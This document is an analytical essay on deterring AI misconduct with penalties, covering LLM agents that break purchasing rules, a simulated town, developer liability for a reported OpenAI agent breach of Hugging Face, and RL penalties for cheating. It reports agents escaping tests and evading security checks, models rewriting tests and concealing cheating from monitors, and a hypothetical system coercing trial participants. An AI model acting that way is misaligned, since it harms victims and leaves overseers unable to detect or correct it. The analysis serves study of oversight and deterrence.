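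Some versions of the instructions didn't mention enforcement. Others described a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit, or a $7,200 fine with a "likely" one. Compliance costs an extra $2,400, so an agent that cared only about expected cost would break the rule under the smallest fine unless an audit was certain. It would comply under the middle fine if the chance of an audit was above 50%, and under the largest if it was above 33%.

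The researchers ran each condition 25 times. When the rule was a command and the instructions mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. Adding the small, unlikely fine cut its compliance to 34%, and the large, likely fine brought it back to 100%. Comparing costs could explain the drop and the recovery, but not the full compliance without a fine, when breaking the rule would have saved $2,400 at no stated cost. Gemini must have obeyed that command for some other reason, which mattered less once the instructions mentioned a weak penalty.

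Okamoto and colleagues attribute this result to the same effect as in the daycare centres. Alternatively, a low chance of an audit may signal that the state doesn't take its own rule seriously. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it always paired the small fine with the unlikely audit.

Other models reacted differently, and the wording of the rule had a large effect. The table shows the five models whose compliance fell most when the researchers added the small fine to a neutral statement that the regulation existed.

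| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine | Neutral statement, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

Five of the twelve models, including Grok and Nemotron, obeyed the command every time, whether or not the instructions mentioned the small fine. With 25 trials, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Gemini's 66-point fall is far too large to be chance, but Kimi's seven-point fall under the command could be.

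Results from further conditions suggest that the models were not calculating expected costs. The researchers combined the neutral statement with a company board policy that put cost first. Compliance fell to between 0% and 4% in Kimi, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and Gemma 4, whatever the fine. But with a $7,200 fine and a likely audit, the certified supplier was cheaper on average, so an agent that put cost first and calculated expected costs would have chosen it.

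News of enforcement, by contrast, sharply increased compliance. With the small fine, telling the assistant that another company had paid a fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%, although the stated fine and chance of an audit were unchanged. An agent might reasonably raise its estimate of the chance of an "unlikely" audit after such news, but a $2,400 fine would justify compliance only if the agent treated the audit as certain.

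The study doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier. The size of the fine and the chance of an audit rose together, and the instructions gave the chance only in words, which each model may read differently. A direct test would hold the expected fine constant, for example by comparing a guaranteed fine of $3,000 with a 10% chance of a $30,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $300,000 fine. An agent that responded to expected penalties would comply equally often in all three cases, because each costs more on average than the $2,400 saving.

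Ten of the twelve models were open-weights, meaning companies can run and adapt them on their own, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently. For models like Gemini, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of fines out of the instructions, which is the reverse of what Lemley and Casey's argument requires. Leaving it out makes sense for a company whose agent already obeys commands, but it would do nothing for an agent that ignores them.

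### Agents that face the penalty themselves

In the purchasing experiment, the company would have paid the fine, but in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) the agents bore the penalties themselves. The study put ten agents, all running on a Grok model, in a simulated town where they could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, rob or commit arson. Crime earned an agent points called Influence, which raised its pay. A victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender lost points if the report was proved.

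The researchers compared two systems of proof over five runs each. Under the first, a report succeeded with a probability taken from Australian police figures, such as 30% for a punch. Under the second, a signed record of every action proved any accurate report. The agents committed 154 crimes with the uncertain proof and 118 with the record.

One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of these 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the median time until the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a drawback.

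An agent that calculated perfectly would also have kept offending, so Anchor's persistence doesn't show that it ignored the expected penalty. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained 80 points and a proven report lost 210. Only about a third of crimes led to a report, so the expected penalty was 69 points with the record and 34 without it. To cancel the gain, the penalty for a proven report would have had to be about 240 points with the record and 500 without it.

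The other nine agents fit the calculating model less well. They could have profited from crime too, but together they committed only 39 of the 272 crimes. Removing the effects of Influence in an earlier experiment didn't clearly change the amount of crime either. An agent's profile seems to have mattered more than its incentives.

Those nine agents committed 11 crimes when proof was certain, compared with 28 when it was not. This resembles the finding that certainty deters people, but the agents' instructions also differed. Agents in the runs with the record read that a reported crime was always proven, while those in the other runs read only that it might be. The difference in crimes may come from that sentence and not from anything the agents experienced. The numbers are also small and vary widely between runs.

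### Models that imitate people

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer response to punishment, but on a different task. They gave a model the profile of an imaginary person, including age, income and drug use, and a temptation such as an expensive handbag in a shop window. The model had to predict whether that person would steal the bag, borrow money or walk away. They repeated this for 10,000 profiles and varied how severe the person thought the punishment would be.

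With no expected punishment, the simulated crime rate rose sharply. The rate fell as the punishment became harsher, and in the country studied most closely it reached zero once theft carried one to two years in prison. The punishment levels differed mainly in severity, but some wording, such as "serious consequences likely", also suggested how likely punishment was, so the size of the penalty and its probability are partly mixed here too.

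A crime rate of zero among 10,000 people is suspicious, since people steal even where they can go to prison for it. The models may have learned that crime should fall as punishment rises and applied that pattern too strictly. Their accuracy also varied. For the same country, Qwen2.5 gave a theft rate of 1.16%, compared with a recorded rate of 1.35%, while Llama 3.3 gave an assault rate of 12%, compared with a recorded rate of 0.26%.

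The purchasing experiment and the simulated town measure what agents do with the goals in their instructions, while *Law in Silico* measures what models expect people to do. A model can predict correctly that prison would deter a shoplifter and still, as an agent, break a purchasing rule to save its employer money. In a second simulation by Wang and colleagues, a company agent was instructed to maximise its capital. When new laws closed off one way of exploiting workers, it switched to another that they didn't cover. A fine counted as a loss for this agent because its goal was money, whereas a sanction could help Anchor achieve its goal of conflict.

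The sanctions in the town also left Anchor's profile and the model's weights unchanged, whereas a penalty in training alters the weights, so Anchor was still working from the same instructions an hour after each sanction. A larger multiplier might have made crime unprofitable, but it wouldn't have stopped an agent that put conflict ahead of points. The researchers prevented all crime by having the software refuse the four criminal actions, though Anchor kept attempting them.

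## Liability of AI developers for harms that are hard to observe

When an AI agent ignores penalties, a court can still make its developer pay for the harm. This gives the developer a reason to build a safer agent, provided it expects to pay. It may escape payment because nobody notices the harm, or because the victim never learns that an AI system was responsible or whose system it was. Even a victim who identifies the developer may be unable to prove that the system caused the loss, and one who wins in court may find that the developer can't pay.

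The detection probability falls when victims fail to notice a harm, trace it to a developer or prove its cause. A multiplier can make up for these failures if they happen only some of the time. Suppose victims notice half of the harms, trace 40% of those to a developer, and can prove the cause in half of the cases they trace. The developer pays for one harm in ten, so the multiplier is ten. If any of these steps always fails, the developer never pays and there is no award to multiply. A multiplier also doesn't help victims who can't collect the damages they are awarded.

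### Unnoticed harm and missing proof

Lemley and Casey observe that a system can achieve the goal people set for it by means they would reject. Their example is a parole algorithm that minimises repeat offending through racial profiling. Prisoners may not notice that the algorithm is biased against black people, and the authority using it may not notice either, because the algorithm may look successful by the measure the authority cares about. If outside researchers eventually expose one such algorithm in five, multiplying the penalty by five would give developers the right incentive to test for bias before they sell.

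Even after someone exposes the bias, individual prisoners may be unable to prove that it harmed them. Suppose the algorithm refuses parole to 600 of 1,000 black prisoners, and would have refused 500 if it had treated them like similar white prisoners. The bias kept 100 people in prison, but each of the 600 has only a one-in-six chance of being one of them. A court that asks whether bias probably caused a particular refusal will reject all 600 claims, however large the penalty multiplier is.

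Group lawsuits can address this problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) points out that some AI injuries can be detected only statistically, across a group, and that courts can prove harm and assign remedies at that level. If each wrongful refusal does $50,000 of harm, a court could order the developer to pay $5 million and divide it among the 600 prisoners. The developer would then pay for all the harm without any multiplier. But AI can also make group lawsuits harder, because a system that treats every customer differently may leave customers with too little in common to sue together.

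Sometimes the connection between a developer's conduct and the harm is too remote even for a group lawsuit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be central to AI governance, doubts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that claims over AI-generated misinformation or election interference would succeed. He also imagines a developer that publishes technical details about its model. Weaker rivals use them to catch up, and the leading companies respond by moving faster and taking less care. Weil thinks it would be neither fair nor feasible to make the first developer pay for the resulting harm.

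He also describes cases in which the victim has a good claim but can't collect. A foreign developer may have few assets in the country where it did the harm, and many governments are immune from lawsuits over their own use of AI. A treaty could let a victim enforce a judgment abroad, which would help the victim more than doubling the damages would.

### The Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the attack and recognised that an autonomous AI agent was behind it, but didn't know whose. It said so publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for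 Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, but it had noticed its agents misbehaving weeks before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw models in testing reach the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and staff on duty decided that the test didn't need to stop.

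Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. Its security team had records of more than 17,000 events from the attack and knew how to analyse them with AI. But the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked the material, so the team had to run an open-weight model on its own machines. A small business might have missed the attack or blamed human hackers.

The multiplier suits break-ins like this one, because the damage is limited, the developer can pay, and victims sometimes find out who was responsible. If such a break-in does $5 million of harm and victims identify the developer one time in five, the award should be $25 million. But the true rate of identification is hard to establish. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the cases. Many of these may have harmed nobody outside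 the company. Without the details, nobody can work out how many harmed outsiders, or what share of those victims learned the cause.

A victim who identifies the developer still has to win in court. A California law in force since January 2026 removes one possible defence, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without such a law, developers might most easily avoid paying for harm caused by the systems they control least. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI over the break-in in September (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI called the lawsuit completely without merit.

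California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties and court orders. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. A court can order a company to change unsafe practices without estimating a penalty multiplier, because the order doesn't depend on how often victims detect the harm. But someone has to discover the practices first, and in this case that happened because of the hack.

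### Charging for catastrophes through smaller incidents

If a catastrophe ended the legal system, no court would be left to punish the developer, and if one killed a million people, the developer couldn't pay the full damages. The probability of full payment is zero in both cases, so the formula *h*/*p* is undefined. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging developers for such uninsurable risks earlier. When a system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, but could have caused a far worse one, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the worse harm.

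Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and several fall ill and sue. The system happened to reveal its misalignment in a way that did limited damage, but its developer couldn't have been confident of that outcome beforehand.

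Suppose that deploying a system carries a 1% chance of a $100 million incident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe for which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $1 million from the incident and $100 million from the catastrophe. A developer that pays only compensation expects to pay $1 million, about 1% of the total. To make it expect to pay the other $100 million, a court has to add $10 billion in punitive damages when the incident happens, because the incident has only a 1% chance of happening. The developer then has a 1% chance of paying $10.1 billion, so its expected payment is $101 million, which equals the total expected harm.

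In general, let *q* be the chance of the smaller incident and *h* its harm, and let *Q* and *H* be the chance and harm of the catastrophe. If the developer always pays after an incident, the right award is

f = h + QH / q.

If it pays only with probability *p*, because some incidents go unnoticed or untraced, the award becomes

f = (h + QH / q) / p.

With a 25% chance of payment, the $10.1 billion award rises to $40.4 billion. If there is no risk of catastrophe, *Q* is zero and the formula is the ordinary multiplier, *h*/*p*. The ordinary rule makes the cases that courts punish cover the cost of similar cases they miss, whereas Weil's version makes them cover the cost of a different and much larger harm that no court could ever punish.

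Most systems could do several kinds of smaller harm, so Weil needs a way to divide the bill among plaintiffs. His formula for one plaintiff's share is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

*N* is the expected uninsurable harm, *CP* is the plaintiff's compensation and *CT* is the total payable harm that the system was expected to do. The last fraction measures how closely this plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophe, relative to the average for all payable injuries. The example has only one kind of incident, so this fraction is one. *N* and *CP* are each $100 million and *CT* is $1 million, which again gives $10 billion.

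Weil suggests that a court could estimate *CT* from the harm the system actually did, since the developer would probably withdraw it afterwards. This works if smaller incidents are so common that the actual total is close to the expected one. In the example, however, the actual harm after an incident is $100 million, a hundred times the expected harm, so the court would award $100 million in punitive damages instead of $10 billion. The developer would then expect to pay only $1 million for a $100 million risk.

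The court also has to decide which harms count as uninsurable. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil says that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. If a developer creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $500 billion accident, a court using the higher threshold would leave that risk out of the punitive damages, on the assumption that the developer will pay if the accident happens. A developer with a $10 billion policy and few assets would pay only about 2% of the harm. Weil would begin with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that could show it had more coverage.

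### Legal novelty and weak links

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would remove that requirement for these cases. Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this use of punitive damages has no precedent and may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. The award in the example is 100 times the compensation, far above the single-digit ratios that the Supreme Court prefers. A legislature could remove the malice or recklessness requirement by statute, but it couldn't override a constitutional limit.

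Trout also argues that courts may struggle to find smaller harms connected to the catastrophic ones. Weil accepts that his method fails for catastrophes that come without warning shots, meaning less serious but related incidents. Both were speculating in 2024, and at least one kind of warning shot has since become fairly common. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better containment would probably have prevented some of these incidents and would also make a more dangerous escape less likely. But a system that behaved well until it was able to do enormous damage would produce no warning shots.

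Weil accounts for weak connections by weighting each smaller harm by its elasticity, which measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the developer reduces that harm. If precautions that halve the smaller harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is one. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, it is 0.2.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of escaping from a test and doing $50 million of damage, and a 1% chance of making billing errors that cost customers $50 million. The elasticity is 0.8 for escapes and 0.2 for billing errors, an average of 0.5. Without the weights, the court would add $5 billion in punitive damages in either case. With them, it adds $8 billion after an escape and $2 billion after the billing errors. The developer still expects to pay $100 million for the catastrophe, but now has much more reason to work on containment than billing.

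However, these weights only determine how the total damages are divided between the incidents. If the elasticities were 0.08 and 0.02, the formula would produce the same awards, even though preventing either incident would barely affect the risk of catastrophe. The court would therefore need to check that the connection between the incidents and the catastrophic risk is strong enough before using the formula. Weil says that punitive damages should apply only where precautions against the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk, but he doesn't give a minimum elasticity.

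### What courts would have to estimate

To estimate *N*, Weil would have experts test an AI model for each way it might cause a catastrophe. They would estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe that way, and the chance that it would do so if it were capable. If those chances are 2% and 1 in 2,000, the combined risk is the 1 in 100,000 used above. The total expected harm from all the ways examined is a minimum, because the experts may have missed others.

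The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at deployment. By the trial, jurors would know that the catastrophe didn't happen. They would also know that the system misbehaved, which could lead them to overestimate the risk the developer should have expected.

Trout expects the results to be inconsistent between courts and to miss much of what experts know. The plaintiff's expert might put the chance that a capable system would act at 1 in 2,000, and the developer's expert might put it at 1 in 200,000. Punitive damages would be $10 billion on the first estimate and $100 million on the second, and there are no past catastrophes to show which is more accurate. Trout therefore suspects that developers would see good lawyers as a safer investment than good safety research. Persuading the jury to halve the plaintiff's estimate would save the developer $5 billion.

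Weil replies in the AXRP interview that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they aren't consistently wrong in one direction. If a jury is equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion, the developer still expects to pay $10 billion after an incident. This holds if the developer can pay $19 billion. A developer that has only $10 billion would pay either $1 billion or $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion, so even unbiased mistakes weaken deterrence.

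Putting a value on extinction makes the awards even larger. Weil's written example is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that comes to $80 billion. This leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If the chance of a smaller incident were 1%, the punitive damages would have to be $8 trillion. Nobody could pay that, although Weil's method moves the charge to the smaller incident because nobody could pay damages for extinction.

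### The incentive to suppress small incidents

If small incidents cost billions, developers will try hard to avoid them, perhaps by methods that leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. A developer might train a system out of the minor misconduct that customers notice without changing how it would behave when the stakes were higher. There would then be fewer minor incidents to warn people of the larger risk that remained.

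Weil's formula partly prevents this because, like Craswell's case-by-case multiplier, it raises the award as smaller incidents become rarer. If the developer halves the chance of an incident from 1% to 0.5% but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the punitive damages double to $20 billion, so it still expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages. It saves only $500,000 in expected compensation. Weil notes that the formula doesn't work if the developer eliminates the compensable harm altogether, because it then never faces an award.

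The exception is broader than that once punitive damages exceed what the developer can pay, which the table assumes is $20 billion.

| Chance of a payable incident | Punitive damages required | Expected punitive payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 0.5% | $20 billion | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $20 million |
| Zero | No case to attach them to | Nothing |

Once the chance of a small incident falls below 0.5%, making such incidents rarer saves the developer money even if the catastrophe is as likely as before. A poorer developer reaches that point sooner. For one that can pay only $5 billion, the threshold is 2%, so in the example it saves money from the start.

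Very large awards would also discourage developers from admitting responsibility. When OpenAI said in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had not publicly identified the attacker. If a company in that position expected to pay $10.1 billion and thought it had an even chance of never being found out, it would save about $5 billion on average by saying nothing. Weil's proposal would therefore need to reduce awards by at least half for developers that come forward.

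### Government insurance

Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, before anything goes wrong, based on the expected cost of uninsurable disasters. For the system in the example, the fee would be $100 million. The table compares this policy with the other two, assuming that the developer can always pay and that no catastrophe occurs.

| Policy | Payment if nothing happens | Payment after a $100 million incident | Expected payment |
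|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | Nothing | $100 million | $1 million |
| Compensation and Weil's punitive damages | Nothing | $10.1 billion | $101 million |
| Compensation and an advance fee | $100 million | $200 million | $101 million |

The fee and the punitive damages cost a rich developer the same on average, but a poorer developer expects to lose less from the damages. A developer with $1 billion can lose at most that amount after an incident, so the threat of a $10.1 billion award costs it an expected $10 million, while it would have to pay the $100 million fee in full. If the fee were $80 billion, as it would be for the extinction risk above, the developer couldn't train the system at all, whereas under Weil's proposal it could go ahead and risk bankruptcy. The fee also doesn't depend on warning shots, so hiding them wouldn't reduce it unless the experts who estimate the risk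 rely on reported incidents.

Governments already insure some risks that private companies won't cover in full, including terrorism and nuclear accidents. Trout criticises the American nuclear scheme because it set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely. His own scheme could have the same flaw. He suggests asking experts how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. A fee based only on their answer would be the same for careful and careless developers. It would reward care only if the experts also compared individual developers' safeguards.

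The experts would include the developers, who know most about their systems but want low fees. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays a bonus for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to put a risk at one in 1,000, and 20% do, the people who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly if enough others do. Trout would also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and would fine respondents who coordinated their answers.

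The bonus depends on other people's answers and not on whether disasters happen, so the experts could all be honest and wrong. They would face the same shortage of evidence as Weil's juries. But a single annual survey would at least give every developer the same estimate before it trained a system, instead of estimates from different juries years later.

Trout calls the scheme insurance, but admits that a government would be as unable as any company to pay for an existential catastrophe, so for those risks the fee is a tax. He would spend the money on safety research, adding to what developers contribute to projects they choose, and adding more for projects with more contributors. Weil points out that liability alone gives a developer too little reason to pay for such research, because its rivals can use the results for free.

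### Outside audits

An auditor can find unsafe practices before they do any harm, so fines can be smaller. Suppose a secure test environment costs $20 million, and an auditor has an 80% chance of noticing if a developer goes without one. Any fine above $25 million makes the secure environment the cheaper choice. The regulator can set that fine without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe, though it must still decide that the environment is worth $20 million.

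An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to criticise it. Enron had an outside auditor too.

The review of the Hugging Face incident shows how an audit's scope limits what it can find. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They produced a 91-page analysis of those days, when many of the key events took place. The escape that OpenAI's team saw in May and the decision in June to let the test continue fell outside that period. OpenAI described them in its own report, but a company with more to hide could have left them out.

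METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid being noticed by people. An auditor who read only the automated alerts would miss some of what such agents did. An auditor who could choose which tests to examine and see the full records could find out how many of the 80 or more episodes in California's complaint had harmed outsiders. A court could use that number to begin estimating how often victims learn which company's agents harmed them, and so how large a multiplier to apply.

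## Penalties for detected misconduct in AI training

A developer that has to pay for its system's misconduct can try to train the system out of it. The usual method is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, and a grading program gives each attempt a score called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make higher-scoring attempts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. When a monitor catches the model cheating, as when a coding model rewrites the tests that its program has to pass, the developer penalises it by subtracting points from the reward.

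The multiplier looks well suited to training, where the penalty is points subtracted from the reward instead of a fine. Cheating becomes less common if it earns a lower average reward than the alternatives, even if the model doesn't know about the penalty. The agents in the purchasing experiment, by contrast, only read about a fine.

### The noise from rare penalties

Under the multiplier formula, the penalty is *h*/*p* with probability *p* and zero otherwise, so its mean is the harm, *h*. Its variance is

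p (h/p)² − h² = h² (1 − p) / p.

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how much the penalty typically differs from its mean. It is 1.7 times *h* at a 25% detection probability and about ten times *h* at 1%.

Training software has to estimate the average penalty from a limited number of attempts. Suppose a batch contains 100 cheating attempts and the detection probability is 1%. The monitor has a 37% chance of catching none of them, which makes the average penalty zero, and a 26% chance of catching two or more, which makes it at least twice *h*. For the average to come within about 10% of *h*, the batch must contain roughly 9,900 cheating attempts, compared with 300 when the detection probability is 25%.

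These errors tend to cancel over a long training run, but each detection still subtracts 100*h* at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that extremely large values can make changes to a model too aggressive. Developers therefore often rescale rewards before training on them, which can remove the multiplier along with the noise.

### When a larger penalty has no effect

One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the workhorse of current training on problems with checkable answers. The software collects a group of attempts at the same task, commonly 8 or 16, and compares their rewards. Attempt *i* gets the score

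Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where *R*ᵢ is its reward, *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive score makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative score makes it less likely.

Suppose all *G* attempts in a group earn the same reward, except that the developer subtracts a penalty *F* from one of them. The average falls by *F*/*G*. The penalised attempt is then *F*(*G* − 1)/*G* below the average, and each of the others is *F*/*G* above it. The standard deviation works out at *F*√(*G* − 1)/*G*, so the penalised attempt scores

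−[F(G − 1)/G] / [F√(G − 1)/G] = −√(G − 1).

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty. In a group of eight attempts with otherwise equal rewards, the penalised attempt scores −2.65 whether it lost one point or a million, and each of the others scores 0.38. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no attempt in a group of *G* can score above √(*G* − 1) or below −√(*G* − 1), even if the other rewards differ. Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which changes the limit to (*G* − 1)/√*G*. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives this limit as 2.47 for a group of eight.

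A developer using this method can't make up for missed cheats by raising the penalty. Suppose a task is too hard for the model, so seven honest attempts earn nothing. The eighth attempt cheats and earns one point if the monitor misses it. An undetected cheat scores 2.65. A detected one scores −2.65, provided the penalty is larger than the point it gained. The average score for cheating is

2.65 (1 − 2p),

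which is positive whenever the detection probability is below 50%. At 10% it is 2.12, so training encourages cheating however large the penalty is.

If several attempts cheat, the size of the penalty matters up to a point. Suppose four of the eight cheat and the monitor catches one. If that one loses two points, the four cheats have a combined score of about 1.5, so training still encourages cheating on balance. Raising the penalty pushes the combined score down towards −1.5 but never below it. If all eight cheat and the monitor catches one, the seven that escaped each score 0.38 and become more likely, as does whatever made them harder to catch.

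A very large penalty also shrinks the score differences between honest attempts. Suppose four attempts solve a task and earn one point each, three fail and earn nothing, and the monitor catches the eighth cheating. If the cheat earns nothing, a solution's normalized score is 2 higher than an honest failure's. If the penalty lowers the cheat's reward to −100, the difference is only 0.03, so the model learns almost nothing from that group about how to solve the task. Li and colleagues propose a method that preserves these differences by limiting the effect of extreme rewards. But their method treats extreme rewards as errors to suppress, whereas a developer who multiplies a penalty intends the reward to be extreme.

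Developers can avoid the limit by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, explains how to switch the division off. In a group of eight, a lone penalised attempt then scores −0.875*F*, so the multiplier affects the score again, but the noise also returns. Some researchers already omit the division for other reasons. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that dividing gives similar scores to rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the first group differs much more in quality. In its tests, the model improved faster without the division. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also omits it from every method it compares.

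Two fixes only partly restore the multiplier. The TRL library can divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch instead of one group. In a batch of 1,024 otherwise equal attempts, a lone penalised attempt would score about −28 instead of −2.65, but a larger penalty wouldn't lower its score further. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) sets a minimum for the denominator during one phase of training. This stops the software from magnifying small differences in reward, but the minimum has no effect when a large penalty pushes the standard deviation above it.

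### A penalty that favours concealment

Hochberg, who works at an institute of evolutionary science, models training as a form of selection in which the behaviours that earn the most become more common. His model assumes that training follows average payoffs, without the normalisation described above, so the multiplier is more likely to work in it. The agent earns one point for completing a task. It loses 0.05 points for honest work on a task it can solve, 0.01 for cheating, and another 0.02 for concealing the cheating. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. Hochberg chose these values for illustration and didn't measure them in a real system.

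Without a penalty, open cheating earns 0.99, slightly more than the 0.95 from honest work, so it becomes more common on every task. If the developer withholds the point whenever the monitor detects cheating, honest work becomes the best choice on a task that the agent knows it can solve, because concealed cheating earns an average of only 0.87. On a task with no honest solution, giving up earns nothing, so concealed cheating is the better choice. The table shows the average payoffs on such a task as the total loss from detection, including the withheld point, increases.

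| Total loss if detected | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | Advantage of concealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 | −3.51 | 0.47 | 3.98 |
| 9.7 | −7.74 | 0 | 7.74 |

A developer that has seen only open cheating would put the detection probability at 90%. Open cheating gains 0.99, so the developer would expect a total loss just above 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, to stop it. That loss does stop open cheating, but concealed cheating still gains 0.86 on average. Stopping concealed cheating as well takes a total loss above 0.97/0.1, or 9.7, which means adding a fine of more than 8.7 to the withheld point. Hylton recommends this calculation, dividing the gain by the detection probability, for conduct that should stop altogether. But the developer needs the detection probability for concealed cheating, which it can't work out from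 the monitor's alarms.

Raising the fine also makes concealment more attractive relative to open cheating. Each extra point of loss lowers the average score from open cheating by 0.9 points and from concealed cheating by only 0.1, so the advantage of concealing grows by 0.8. Malik's model has a similar effect, but hiding has such a small downside here that it is worthwhile once the total loss exceeds 0.025. A larger fine also speeds up the shift to concealment, because in Hochberg's model the time that concealed cheating takes to overtake open cheating is inversely proportional to the advantage of concealing. With a total loss of five points, the shift would take about a fifth as long as with a loss of one, and concealed cheating would still be the best choice on unsolvable tasks.

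Larger fines help more when the agent isn't sure whether it can solve a task. If it estimates a probability *w* that the task is unsolvable, honest work earns an average of 0.95(1 − *w*) points. When the developer only withholds the point for detected cheating, concealed cheating earns more than honest work once *w* is above about 8%. If the agent instead loses five points in total when caught, the threshold rises to about 51%. A fine too small to stop concealed cheating on tasks the agent considers unsolvable can therefore still make honest work the better choice on many difficult ones.

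False alarms raise the required fine. Suppose the monitor also flags 5% of honest attempts. An agent that gives up on an unsolvable task is now sometimes fined too, so cheating raises its chance of a fine by only five percentage points. The fine then has to exceed 0.87/0.05, or 17.4, twice the earlier figure. If the monitor flags 10% of honest attempts, as often as it flags concealed cheating, no fine can deter cheating, because a larger fine lowers the expected reward of both equally. Concealed cheating would even score 0.02 points higher than honest work on solvable tasks, whatever the fine. Legal penalties likewise fail to deter crime when courts punish innocent people as often as guilty ones.

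Concealed cheating may not have time to spread if it starts very rare. In Hochberg's simulations of an agent learning by trial and error, concealed cheating became the dominant behaviour on unsolvable tasks after a median of 250 updates when it began at about 1% of behaviour, and after 18,450 when it began at about 0.1%. It still wasn't dominant after 20,000 updates in seven of the 20 runs that started at 0.1%. A more sophisticated optimiser shortened the delay considerably. A penalty might therefore work throughout one training run but fail in a longer one.

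### Removing the reward for cheating

A developer can avoid having to estimate the detection probability by making sure cheating earns no reward. For a coding agent, the developer can make the test files read-only, score programs with tests the agent never sees, and remove tasks that have no solution. In Hochberg's example, open cheating then earns −0.01 and concealed cheating −0.03, whether or not the monitor detects it. Giving up earns zero, so on every task the agent does better by giving up than by cheating.

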